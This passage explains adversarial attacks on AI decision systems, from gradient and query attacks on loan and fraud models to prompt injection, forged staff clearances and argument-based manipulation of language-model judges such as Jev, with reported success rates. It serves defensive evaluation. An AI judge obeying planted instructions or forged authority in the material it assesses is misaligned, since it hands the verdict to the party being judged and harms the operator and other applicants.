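Although the rate of attempts is unknown, these cases show that a threat model should include hidden instructions. Lawyers tried them under their own names, at the risk of losing their licences, and the Connecticut plaintiff tried them on a court that did not use AI. Someone who applies for a loan or appeals an account ban under a false name risks much less.

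## Finding inputs that flip a scoring or image model

Kireev and colleagues write the standard version of a refused applicant's search as

maximise L(f(x′), y) over x′ in F(x, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the original row, y is its right answer and f is the model. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. F is the set of rows the attacker could submit, and ε limits the size of the change. For an applicant who won't repay, the right answer is a refusal, so a higher loss means a score closer to approval.

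### A credit model small enough to attack by hand

Suppose a lender scores applicants with

z = −2.2 − 3.0 × utilisation + 0.4 × accounts + 0.8 × income

and approves anyone whose z is at least 0. Utilisation is the share of her credit limit that the applicant is using, accounts is the number of credit accounts she has open, and income is in units of $10,000. An applicant with a utilisation of 0.6, three accounts and an income of $30,000 scores −2.2 − 1.8 + 1.2 + 2.4 = −0.4, so the lender refuses her. Any one of three changes would get her approved. Whether the change is improvement, gaming or fraud depends on how she makes it. The table assumes that she owes $6,000 on a total limit of $10,000.

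| Change | New z | Improvement | Gaming | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation down by 0.134 | 0.002 | Repay $1,340 | Get the limit raised to about $12,900 and repay nothing | Understate the balance |
| One more account | 0 | None, since an extra account doesn't help her repay | Open a card she doesn't need | List an account that isn't hers |
| $5,000 more stated income | 0 | Get a better-paid job | Work overtime only until the loan comes through | Invent the extra income |

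A lending model receives the same row of data whether an applicant's $5,000 raise is real or invented, so retraining can't teach it to tell the difference. The lender has to check evidence outside that row, such as a payslip.

### Following the gradient

The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each input changes. With white-box access, an attacker can calculate it. The one-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every input by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

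x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

In the toy model this means lower utilisation, more accounts and more income. Together these changes raise z by (3.0 + 0.4 + 0.8)ε = 4.2ε, so an ε of 0.096 is enough. The new row has a utilisation of 0.504, an income of $30,960 and 3.096 accounts. Each change is smaller than the single changes in the table, but the number of accounts must be whole, so a lender's form would reject the row.

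The toy model's slopes are the same everywhere. In a neural network they vary, so a direction that helps at the start may stop helping halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))].

Proj pulls back any input that has moved more than ε from its original value.

PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM's single step, but a bad choice of step size α can make it weaker. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tested both methods on a neural network that detects network intrusions, averaging its accuracy over attack sizes from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per input. Average accuracy was 0.713 under FGSM, 0.761 under PGD with ten steps of 0.01, and 0.674 under PGD with ten steps of 0.1. The smaller steps probably did less damage because ten of them can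 move an input by at most 0.1, a third of the largest change allowed. An operator who tests with a badly tuned attack will think the model is safer than it is.

### Searching with queries

An attacker who sees only the score can measure the gradient instead of calculating it. If the applicant raises her utilisation from 0.60 to 0.61 and z falls by 0.03, the slope is −3.0. Four queries, one for the original row and one for a change to each input, are enough to recover the whole toy model. The ZOO attack estimates gradients this way. Square Attack also needs scores but does not estimate gradients. It makes a random change to some of the inputs, keeps the change if the loss rises, and tries again.

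HopSkipJump needs only the model's decision. Suppose the applicant knows the lender refuses her at a utilisation of 0.6 and would approve her at 0.4. She tries 0.5 (refused), then 0.45 (approved), then 0.475 (refused), halving the gap each time. After ten tries she knows the cut-off to within 0.0002. When the model takes many inputs, the attack also samples points near the boundary to estimate its slope, then uses the slope to look for an approved row closer to the original.

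### Practising on a substitute

A loan applicant gets only a few tries, so she may do better to attack a substitute model and rely on transfer. The substitute can be quite inaccurate, because FGSM uses only the sign of each slope. A substitute with weights of −2.0, 0.7 and 0.5 gives the same changes as the lender's model with −3.0, 0.4 and 0.8. Changes just large enough to flip the substitute's decision may be too small to flip the lender's, so a careful attacker makes them a little larger.

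In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack transfers between fraud models, using a set of 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. FGSM cut the share of frauds that a logistic regression caught from 92% to 56%. They report that the altered payments were also effective against a random forest, a model made of many decision trees.

The experiment is better evidence that adversarial examples transfer between very different models than that a fraudster could make them. The attack moved every input by 2.2, and 28 of the 30 inputs were statistical blends of hidden fields, which nobody can set directly. The 56% is also suspicious because it didn't change when the attack grew larger. In a logistic regression, pushing further in the same direction always lowers the fraud score, so the model should have caught fewer frauds. Perhaps the calculated gradient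 rounded to zero for the payments with the most extreme scores, leaving them unchanged. If so, a better attack would have done more damage.

### Models made of decision trees

Fraud detection and credit scoring often use tree ensembles such as XGBoost. Each decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether credit utilisation is below 0.5, and each path through the tests ends in a number. The ensemble combines the numbers from hundreds of trees. The score jumps when an input crosses a threshold, but a small change, such as moving utilisation from 0.60 to 0.59, usually crosses none, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero.

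This stops attacks that rely on gradients, but not those that use other kinds of search. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked an XGBoost phishing-site detector that was 98.1% accurate on unaltered data.

| Attack | What it uses | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Slopes estimated from scores | 0.980 |
| HopSkipJump | Decisions only | 0.653 |
| Square Attack | Random changes, checked against scores | 0.362 |

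Giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference. Testing with ZOO alone would have made the model look almost invulnerable. The attacks could change any input in any way, so the table is more useful for choosing an attack than for estimating what a real phisher could achieve.

The jumps also make an exact search possible. If a model's trees compare utilisation only with 0.3 and 0.5, every value from 0.3 up to 0.5 gives the same score, so the attacker has three cases to check instead of a continuous range. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) uses this to turn the attack into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Each question in the trees becomes a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. One set of constraints keeps the answers consistent, since a value below 0.3 must also be below 0.5. Another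 makes each tree end in exactly one number, and a third requires the total to cross the decision line. A solver then finds the smallest change that satisfies all the constraints.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding out whether any row gets the opposite decision is NP-complete, so the solver will fail on some models, though it worked on the ordinary ones they tried. They also gave a faster method that repeatedly changes whichever single input helps most until the decision flips, but it may miss the smallest change.

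The test case was telling handwritten 2s from 6s. Boosted trees and random forests misclassified at most 0.25% of ordinary images, but smaller changes could fool them than any of the other models among the seven compared. Training the boosted trees to resist changes to a few pixels made them easier to fool with small changes to many pixels. An operator therefore has to decide which changes matter before hardening a model, which is harder for tabular data than for images.

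### Which changes count in a table

Unlike the pixels of an image, the columns of a table have little in common. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers describing 61 attacks on models that take tables as input, and found that most of the gradient-based attacks were adapted from image attacks. These attacks must follow several kinds of rules to produce a valid row.

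Some fields, like date of birth, are fixed. Others take only certain values, such as a whole number of accounts or one loan purpose from a list. Fields can also depend on each other, as when total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt.

Dependencies between features can help the attacker. If the applicant in the toy model opens a card with a $3,000 limit and doesn't use it, she has four accounts, and her utilisation falls from 6,000/10,000 to 6,000/13,000, or 0.46. Her z rises to about 0.42, compared with 0 in the table for an extra account alone.

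Even among valid rows, distance is a poor measure of how hard a change is to make. Kireev and colleagues ask whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small change, which can't be determined from a distance formula. They replace the limit ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε with c(x, x′) ≤ ε, where c is the change's cost to the attacker and ε is now a budget. The cost can depend on direction, since a balance is easier to raise than to lower. In the toy model, getting a new card might take an evening's work while the repayment costs $1,340, even though the card is the larger change in the model's units (1 against 0.134).

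A tester can enforce the rules by discarding invalid rows after the attack or by building the rules into the search. In the toy model, this choice changes the result. FGSM produced an invalid row, with 3.096 accounts. A tester who discards it has no successful attack left and may conclude that the model is safe. If the search instead holds accounts at 3 and changes only the other two inputs, an ε of 0.106 is enough to get the applicant her loan. The resulting row is ordinary, with a utilisation of 0.494 and a stated income of $31,060.

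Testing tools have begun to include such rules. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present one called AURORA in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. It offers versions of its attacks that round numbers and restore a single category. It also gives less weight to attacks that exceed a limit on distance from the original data, so an attack at twice its limit counts a tenth as much as one within it. This keeps absurd rows from dominating the results, but it doesn't measure how expensive a change would be to make.

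### FraudBench

The same problem appears at full scale in *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same models on the same data under different rules for what counts as a successful attack. *FraudBench* used a 10% sample of each of four public datasets and kept a fifth of the sampled data for testing.

| Dataset | Cases | Frauds or defaults | Score without attack | Score under unrestricted attack |
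|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD (card payments) | 284,807 | 0.17% | 0.683 | 0.598 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 590,540 | 3.5% | 0.433 | 0.075 |
| LCLD (Lending Club loans) | 1,340,968 | 20% | 0.308 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 0.626 | 0.005 |

The score is PR-AUC, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model ranks the bad cases above the good ones. A random ranking gets a score roughly equal to the share of bad cases, so 0.105 on the loans is worse than chance. These scores are for a small neural network. Zeng and colleagues also tested XGBoost and an ensemble that averages the predictions of a logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network.

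The main attack was CAPGD, a form of PGD for tabular data. It took ten steps and could change each processed input by at most 0.1, which for a numerical field is a tenth of a standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues then counted valid flips, meaning changed predictions on rows that obey all the dataset's rules. They did this in three ways:

| Dataset | Invalid rows discarded afterwards | Rules built into the search | Rules built in, fixed fields locked |
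|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| LCLD | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

These are averages over three runs. CCFD is missing because its inputs are anonymised and have no rules to break.

The jump from 3.7 to 2,832.3 comes mostly from one formula, which calculates a loan's monthly instalment from its amount, interest rate and length. A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months costs $332.14 a month, and a $10,500 loan on the same terms costs $348.75. An unrestricted attack changes the amount and the instalment separately, so almost every row it produces is impossible. When the search recalculates the instalment after each step, the rows stay consistent and the attack still works. Discarding impossible rows made the attack look harmless, with the model scoring 0.306 compared with 0.308 without any attack.

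Locking fields raised the count of valid flips on the loans. Without locking, the attack flipped about 2,830 predictions, but 27% of those flips broke some other rule, leaving 2,071. With locking, it flipped about as many and broke no rules. An attacker with fewer options should never do better, so the 2,071 reflects a failure of the search rather than a limit on the attacker, and the other counts may also be too low.

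On the online payments, locking had the opposite effect and cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that this model depends mostly on fields a fraudster can't change. That may be true, but the test also leaves out some of the easiest changes, such as switching card type, which Kireev and colleagues listed among the inputs a card fraudster could change. The data mark the card type in use with a 1 and the others with 0s. The search can change each number by at most 0.1 and then restores a valid row by choosing the type with the largest number, which is always the original.

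The counts also include flips in both directions, so 2,832 isn't the number of bad loans a lender would approve.

Applying the rules also changed which model scored best. Under unrestricted Square Attack on the online payments, the neural network scored highest (0.109) and XGBoost lowest (0.037). After the testers discarded invalid rows, XGBoost scored highest (0.548) and the neural network lowest (0.432). On the loans, the ensemble scored best after the same filtering, yet Square Attack produced 2,836 flips against it and only 290 against XGBoost. FraudBench did not run Square Attack with the rules built in, so its results can't show which type of model best resists a realistic attacker.

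The choice of attack mattered as much. On the card payments, XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, the reverse of what Rajhans and Khawarev found on phishing data. FraudBench gives no size limit for HopSkipJump, which may have made much larger changes to the inputs. The card-payment test set also contained only about ten frauds, so its scores vary a lot between runs. But the gap is too wide to justify relying on a single attack.

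FraudBench also tested defences. Clipping extreme values to within three standard deviations gave no reliable benefit, as expected, because the attack moves each number by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Adversarial training did better on the three datasets with rules.

FraudBench leaves out document checks and penalties, as do the attacks that Niewzwaag and colleagues ran on loan scorers. The most useful figure for an operator is the number of valid flips that benefit the judged party, found by a search that follows the rules and cannot change fixed fields. That figure is a minimum, because a better search could find more.

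### Drawn beards and printed borders

Attackers trying to fool an image-based AI enforcer can change what the camera sees but usually can't edit the file. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, tested seven models that estimate age from a face against a minimum age of 13. They digitally edited photographs of children to add things a child could draw or apply at home.

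On average, drawn stubble flipped 20.8% of correct decisions, lipstick 9.9%, eye makeup 4.8% and a drawn moustache 2.5%. The rates varied widely between models. On one set of photographs, stubble flipped 61.4% of correct decisions by MiVOLO, a specialised age estimator, and 1.4% of those by LLaVA-1.6, a general model that processes images and text. Stubble also flipped decisions more often for Indian children (24.0%) than for East Asian children (13.9%), so the same rule would protect some groups less than others.

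Each change was fixed in advance, with no input optimisation, so a child who could try several looks would probably succeed more often. When Sarridis and colleagues used an image generator to make the beards realistic, the flip rate rose to 36.3%. However, nobody wore these changes in front of a camera, and a platform may combine the face with other signals, such as account activity.

A test on licence plates gives some idea of how much weaker an attack is on physical objects than in digital images. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) used gradients to design a border that surrounds a plate without covering it. The border cut correct readings by 72.5% when pasted digitally into photographs, and by 49.2% when printed and mounted on a car, or 60% in full sun. A second border made the system read one particular false number 13.8%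 of the time.

The work cost less than $100, and AI coding tools wrote all the code. But Kalidasu and Ganapathy had full access to the reader's internals, designed the borders for one car and one open-source system, and did not test them on commercial readers. In flash photographs taken at night, the border meant to prevent readings increased the number of correct readings by 35%.

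## How text changes the verdict of a language-model judge

An applicant trying to get past a loan-scoring model has to find the right numbers to submit. A language-model judge accepts prose, so the party being judged can also try to give it orders or argue with it.

### Rules and evidence in one stream of text

Suppose an online marketplace closes a seller's account under a rule against repeatedly shipping late. Its records show that 9 of her last 60 orders shipped late. She appeals by letter, and a language-model judge decides the appeal. The marketplace's software combines the rule, the record and her letter into one text and sends it to the model. The model processes this text as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next, in this case a verdict.

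The marketplace's rule is text, and the model interprets it using everything in the sequence, including the letter. The letter can therefore affect what the model takes the rule to mean, whereas nothing a loan applicant types can change the lender's threshold. Operators usually mark where a submission begins and ends, and developers train models to give the operator's text priority over the material being judged. But the marks are tokens like any others, and trained models still sometimes confuse the submission with the operator's text, though less often.

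Jev, a typed decision model that TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026, takes the question in a separate field and can return only answers the operator has listed. The seller's letter therefore can't make it return anything else. Its choice among those answers still depends on the letter, as it must for an appeal to serve a purpose.

### Four routes to a different verdict

The letter could change the verdict in four ways.

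| Route | What the letter does | How the marketplace could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Tells the model to reopen the account | An appeal has no reason to address a model |
| False authority | Imitates a staff note saying that a reviewer has cleared the account | Its own log shows no such review |
| Added fact | Says that a courier strike caused the delays | The courier can confirm or deny it |
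| Argument | Says that 9 late orders out of 60 do not amount to "repeatedly" | There is nothing to look up |

Instructions to the judge and forged notes have no honest use in an appeal. A claim about a courier strike may be true, and if so, the marketplace should perhaps reopen the account. The argument accepts the record and only offers a reading of the rule. One letter can combine several of these routes, and they can overlap, since a forged clearance is also a false statement of fact.

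A few attacks use none of these routes. Al Masoud and colleagues describe phrases of about four words, and even single punctuation marks, that raise a judge's score although they give a human reader no reason to raise it. These attacks are closer to the adversarial examples that fool image models.

### Success rates against language-model judges

Only nine of the 45 studies that Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed are about attacks, and in some of those the attacker corrupts the judge's training or scoring rubric. The table gives the main results for attackers who could change only the material being judged.

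| What the attacker added | Judge | Task | Highest reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short phrase found by attacking a smaller model | Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 | Scoring summaries and dialogue | About 70% success |
| An optimised instruction | Open models such as Llama-3-8B | Picking the best answer | 89–99% success |
| Emoji | ShieldLM, a moderation model | Flagging unsafe text | Share flagged fell from 71.9% to 3.5% |
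| A stock opening phrase or punctuation mark | Several, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 | Deciding whether an answer is correct | Up to 80% false approvals |
| The best of 15 known attacks | GPT-4o | Grading text, code and reasoning | About 70% success |

These are the worst cases in each study, and the studies define success differently. In the emoji study, for example, detection fell by an average of only 12% across all ten moderation models. The study of short phrases found that judges that score one text at a time are easier to fool than judges that compare two. Most AI enforcers decide one case at a time, so they use the more easily fooled method.

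Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested each of five judges on 200 cases, 50 from each of four tasks: two sets of chatbot answers, one set of answers from search assistants and one set of code reviews. An attack counted as successful if it moved the judge's score by at least two points or reversed a comparison.

| Judge | Direct instruction | Rare words, then an instruction | Misleading context, then an instruction | Adaptive search |
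|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

The adaptive search kept the most successful candidates, varied them and tried again, for up to 1,000 queries per attack. Against GPT-4, its success rate was only 13 points higher than that of a plain instruction. Each figure has a margin of error of six or seven points. The figures aren't quite flip rates, because Maloyan counted changed verdicts whether or not the original verdict was right. Al Masoud and colleagues attribute the same 73.8% to a 2025 paper by Maloyan and Namiot, so the two sources report the same experiment and aren't independent evidence.

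All five of those models are now old, and newer judges resist crude attacks much better. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, appended a note to the worse answer in each of 300 pairs from two public benchmarks. The note claimed that someone had verified the answer and that it should win. The note reversed between 0.4% and 2.3% of the correct verdicts of Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, presumably because such a note is a good sign that something is wrong with the answer. But the note reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Subramanian had told every judge to ignore claims about grading. The note also never changed, so an attacker who could revise it might have done better.

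The same judges changed their verdicts much more often when the added text looked like ordinary content. Fake citations changed about 30% of each language-model judge's verdicts, including those of Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning. Rewriting the better of two answers in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed between 58% and 91% of verdicts, although two models that audited the rewrites found that most kept the original substance. This sensitivity to tone can also hurt honest people, such as a seller who writes an angry letter because their account was closed by mistake.

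Forged findings still work on some tasks. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent identical attacks to Jev, five language-model judges and two purpose-built safety classifiers. In phishing detection, two forged records of earlier checks made GPT-6 Astra pass 33% of the emails it had flagged, and GPT-5.6 Sol 28%. The rate for three open-weight GLM models was 8–11%. When a sentence described the phishing emails as training examples, Llama Guard 3, one of the safety classifiers, missed 62% of those it had caught before.

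Li and colleagues also sent each judge the same unaltered cases again, and the language-model judges changed between 4.0% and 8.6% of their decisions. An attack that appears to succeed 5% of the time against such a judge may have had no effect, so an operator needs to measure this background rate before testing any attack.

### Why 1.8% is a poor guide to typed decision models

Jev at first seemed almost immune to planted instructions. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) rebuilt 510 cases from a public test of AI agents. In each case, an agent had just received a web page, email or other tool result containing a planted instruction, and Jev had to choose the agent's next action from three options, one of which was the attacker's. Jev chose the attacker's option in 9 cases, or 1.8%. Adding a stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions reduced this to zero. An attack that used Jev's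 probabilities to revise its wording 24 times succeeded in 18 cases, or 3.5%.

In most of those cases the planted text was a small part of a longer document, and the attack succeeded in 13 of 480 such cases (3%), all with the same attacker goal. In the other 30 cases the tool result consisted mostly of the attacker's text, and the attack succeeded in 5 (17%). Thirty cases are too few for a firm estimate, and Wu and Lim call this part of their analysis exploratory. But a seller's letter can easily make up most of the file on her appeal, so the smaller group is the better comparison for appeals.

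Subramanian's results also show that the 1.8% is a poor guide to other tasks and models. The note that reversed at most 2.3% of the large language-model judges' verdicts reversed 23.3% of the verdicts of Jev 1.14, a slightly later version than the one Wu and Lim tested. Across 14 typed decision models, the rate ranged from 0% to 49%, with five models below 5% and nine above 16%. Restricting a model to fixed answers therefore doesn't make it robust, so an operator has to test the particular model it uses.

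The wording of a forgery also affects how often it works. In Li and colleagues' phishing test, a bare claim that an administrator had approved the email got 3–5% of flagged emails past Jev. A forged finding that the email was harmless got up to 24% past it, and two forgeries together got 29% past.

### Adding facts, and arguing without them

Text that contains no instructions or claims of authority has changed verdicts much more often. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) inserted ordinary-looking background details into cases and refined them using the model's probabilities. This changed between 61.4% and 73.2% of the initially correct decisions of four systems, including Jev, to a wrong answer chosen in advance.

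Researchers disagree about whether all of those new decisions were wrong. If a letter adds a courier strike to the seller's case, reopening her account may be the right decision on the changed facts. Xu and colleagues asked three people to rate each of 250 successful insertions, and for 91.6% of the insertions a majority found the text natural and free of decisive evidence for a different answer. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, ran the same attack and found new facts in 99 of its 125 successes. Both results can be true, because a new fact may not be decisive.

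Wang and colleagues then built an attack that was meant to add no facts. They took 100 items from each of three public benchmarks. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, MuSR asks for a conclusion from a long story, and SST-5 asks for a rating of a film review on a five-level scale. They ran the attack on the 216 items that Jev initially answered correctly.

For each item, the attacker could append up to ten comments of at most 400 characters, each labelled as coming from outside. It knew the right answer, could query Jev up to 100 times and saw the probabilities. A language model wrote the comments using one of four approaches at a time:

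- reinterpret a fact already in the record
- add a reasoning step or an exception
- suggest a different reading of the test that the question applies
- argue that a wrong answer has better support

A separately prompted model, without access to the right answer, rejected any comment that stated a new fact, contradicted the record, changed the question, demanded an answer or claimed authority. The search sent the remaining comments to Jev and built on whichever moved Jev's probabilities furthest. In one case, two comments described a sarcastic line in a film review as praise, and the rating rose from negative to neutral.

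The attack flipped 75 of the 216 correct decisions (34.7%), with an average of 14 queries per success. This rate counts only decisions that crossed the threshold by a clear margin. Including those that barely crossed it raises the rate to 44.9%. Of the 75 flips, 72 recurred in all five further runs.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol, which had played no part in the attack, check all 75 successes, and it found no violation in 65. The flip rate is 30.1% if only those 65 are counted. Two graduate students then examined 30 of the successes without knowing which attack had produced them. They never both flagged a new fact, although at least one of them flagged some violation in three cases. Both flagged a new fact in 17 of 30 successes from the *JevOut* attack.

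Five other typed decision models lost between 47% and 67% of the correct decisions tested, while Jev lost between 15% and 31% on the same items. All five are small enough to run on a researcher's own hardware, but size doesn't fully explain their worse results, because a 9-billion-parameter version of one model did no better than a 4-billion-parameter version. On a subset of 59 items, replacing the attack's 12-billion-parameter writer with GPT-6 Luna, a stronger writer, raised the flip rate on Jev from 34% to 58%, counting only flips that passed the check.

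### Broad questions and narrow ones

The attack's success depended heavily on the kind of question. The last column counts only flips that passed the independent check.

| Benchmark | Question | Flips by a clear margin | Any flip | Clear flips that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | A conclusion from a long story | 65.7% | 67.2% | 59.7% |
| BoolQ | Yes or no, from a passage | 22.0% | 29.7% | 17.6% |
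| SST-5 | A rating on five levels | 19.0% | 43.1% | 15.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that holistic judgments, which weigh a whole case at once, are the easiest to sway. The comparison with BoolQ supports this well, since a fixed sentence giving an observer's opinion, borrowed from an earlier attack, flipped half of the MuSR items and none of the BoolQ items. The comparison with SST-5 is weaker evidence because many ratings moved out of the correct range but not far enough to count as clear flips.

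Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern with forged findings. None of their forgeries got a harmful request past Jev when it checked requests against a list of hazards, but the same kinds of forgery worked on phishing, where the judge has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together. In Subramanian's tests, replacing an overall comparison with a checklist of yes-or-no questions lowered the note's success rate against eight of the nine vulnerable models. But the checklist also raised another attack's success rate against one robust model from 5.1% to 21.7%.

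A broad question leaves more for the model to interpret, so an argument can influence the verdict more. Of the successes that needed only one comment, 62% used a comment that reinterpreted the question's test. The marketplace's rule has the same weakness because it doesn't define "repeatedly". If the rule instead closed accounts with more than 10% of orders late, the seller's 15% would settle the matter whatever she argued. However, a precise rule is easier to game, as with a published loan threshold.

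### When a changed decision is a manipulation

To call these flips errors, Wang and colleagues need a definition that doesn't depend on whether a comment is persuasive. They write the correct decision as

D* = R(F),

where R is the rule set by the question and F is the facts of the case. A change of decision is legitimate only if it results from a change of facts by a source with the authority to make one, such as the official record or a designated reviewer. They call every other change a manipulation. If outside comments add no facts, F stays the same. Outsiders can't change R, so D* stays the same too. A model that was right before the comments and changes its answer afterwards must now be wrong.

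The definition addresses a problem with raw success rates, which can count a reasonable change of verdict as a successful attack. In one test by Li and colleagues, an added sentence turned a harmful request into a question about why someone might do such a thing, and GPT-6 Astra then allowed 56% of the requests it had previously blocked. Li and colleagues note that answering the milder question may do little harm, so allowing it isn't necessarily a mistake. Wang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by keeping the facts and the question fixed.

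Their argument assumes, however, that the first decision was right. Unlike a benchmark, a marketplace has no answer key to check this against. Jev got 80 of the 300 benchmark items wrong without any comments, and the attack never ran on those. A comment that added no facts but pointed out a misreading could have corrected some of them, and under the definition that correction would count as manipulation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed defence, which lets only authorised sources change a decision, also holds back comments that point out a real error. They would send such comments to an authorised reviewer.

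Whether listening to arguments helps or hurts depends on who makes them. Suppose the marketplace closes 1,000 accounts, 900 rightly and 100 wrongly. Suppose also that, among accounts that appeal, a good argument reopens 35% of those rightly closed, about the rate at which the attack flipped Jev, and 70% of those wrongly closed.

| Who appeals | Reopened wrongly | Reopened rightly | Wrong decisions left |
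|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Everybody | 315 | 70 | 345 |
| 100 of the rightly closed, 80 of the wrongly closed | 35 | 56 | 79 |

Arguments more than triple the number of errors if everyone argues equally well, but reduce it if mostly people who were wronged take the trouble to argue. AI writing makes appeals easier for everyone, which pushes the marketplace toward the case where everyone argues equally well.

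Wang and colleagues' definition also assumes that each set of facts has one right answer under the rule. If the rule uses a word like "repeatedly", there is no right answer until someone decides what the rule means. Lawyers openly argue in court about how the law applies to agreed facts, and under this definition a lawyer who won that way would have manipulated the judge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may see reinterpreting the test as changing the question. The attack still flipped 15 of 58 items without reinterpreting the test, compared with 20 when it could.

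Wang and colleagues' own audit is another reason for caution, because the two students agreed closely on whether a comment added a fact but hardly at all on whether the added text would change the correct answer. Their agreement on the second question was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it rose only to 0.14 after Wang and colleagues clarified the instructions.

So the definition works well for scoring an experiment with known answers and can serve as a policy on whose word may change a decision, but it is a poor test of whether a particular decision is right. To justify ignoring outside comments, Wang and colleagues cite the theory of cheap talk, in which a rational listener disregards effortless, unverifiable claims if the speaker's interests differ enough from the listener's. The theory applies better to the seller's claim about a courier strike than to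 her argument, because the marketplace can't confirm the strike from its own records but can follow her reasoning and judge whether it holds.

### How far the results carry over to real cases

None of these experiments used a live loan application, court case or account appeal. The evidence on arguments comes from stories, short passages and film reviews in English, and from one version of Jev. Real files are often longer, and an operator may check documents or have a person review the result.

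The attacker's advantages in the experiment are more realistic than they look. Like a loan applicant, a seller gets only a few tries, but if she knows which model the marketplace uses, she can buy access to it and practise. Li and colleagues give Jev's price as $0.042 per million input tokens, so 100 queries of 2,000 tokens each would cost less than one cent. She would have to guess the marketplace's exact question, though some operators may copy TypeSafe's published questions for screening messages.

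The comments in the experiment also went unanswered, but the seller's letter would too, because she has no opponent to point out a strained reading of the rule.

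## Training a model to resist manipulated inputs

Adversarial training means training a model on manipulated inputs, each labelled with the right answer, so that it learns to decide them correctly. For an attacker with a limited budget, Kireev and colleagues write it as

min over θ of the average of [ max L(f_θ(x′), y) over x′ in F(x, y) with c(x, x′) ≤ ε ].

Here θ is the model's weights, and the other symbols mean the same as in the applicant's search. The inner maximum is that search, which finds the most damaging row she can submit. The outer minimum is the developer's search for the weights that perform best on those rows.

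### One training step

The toy lender from earlier scores applicants with z = −2.2 − 3.0 × utilisation + 0.4 × accounts + 0.8 × income and approves anyone who scores 0 or above. One of its past borrowers had a utilisation of 0.6, three accounts and an income of $30,000, and she didn't repay. The model correctly refuses her, with a score of −0.4.

The developer begins by attacking the current model. Changing utilisation and income by 0.106 each lifts the score to 0.003, so the model approves her. The loss, which for a bad loan is ln(1 + eᶻ), rises from 0.51 to 0.69. The developer then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the altered row. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new model is

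z = −2.205 − 3.002 × utilisation + 0.385 × accounts + 0.784 × income.

The altered row now scores about −0.10, a refusal. An applicant with the same finances can search again, but she needs changes of about 0.13 instead of 0.106. Training repeats both parts over many cases, attacking the updated model each time.

### What it costs

An honest applicant with a real utilisation of 0.494 and a real income of $31,060 produces the same row as the manipulated one, so this step would train the model to refuse her too. Training on past borrowers like her who repaid moves the weights back the other way. The resulting model relies less on the fields people can change, and it loses some of the real information in them.

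The resulting loss of accuracy varies. When Rajhans and Khawarev trained a neural network on FGSM examples, it lost 2–4% of its accuracy on ordinary inputs and gained 0.08 to 0.12 in average accuracy under attack. In the card-payment test by Kireev and colleagues, preparing the model for an attacker with a $30 budget reduced its accuracy so much that dropping the inputs the attacker could change would have been better.

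Adversarial training also takes more computation. A PGD attack with 40 steps needs 40 gradient calculations before each update, so training on attacked inputs takes roughly 40 times as long. Attacks that must keep categorical values valid can be slower still. Kireev and colleagues' search can take seconds per example, which is too slow when training needs thousands of examples. So that they can use PGD, they train against an approximation in which a fraudster can partly switch card type for part of the cost. The approximation includes every row a real attacker could afford, plus some impossible ones, so the model may give up accuracy to resist attacks that nobody can make.

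### Training loan scorers against four attacks

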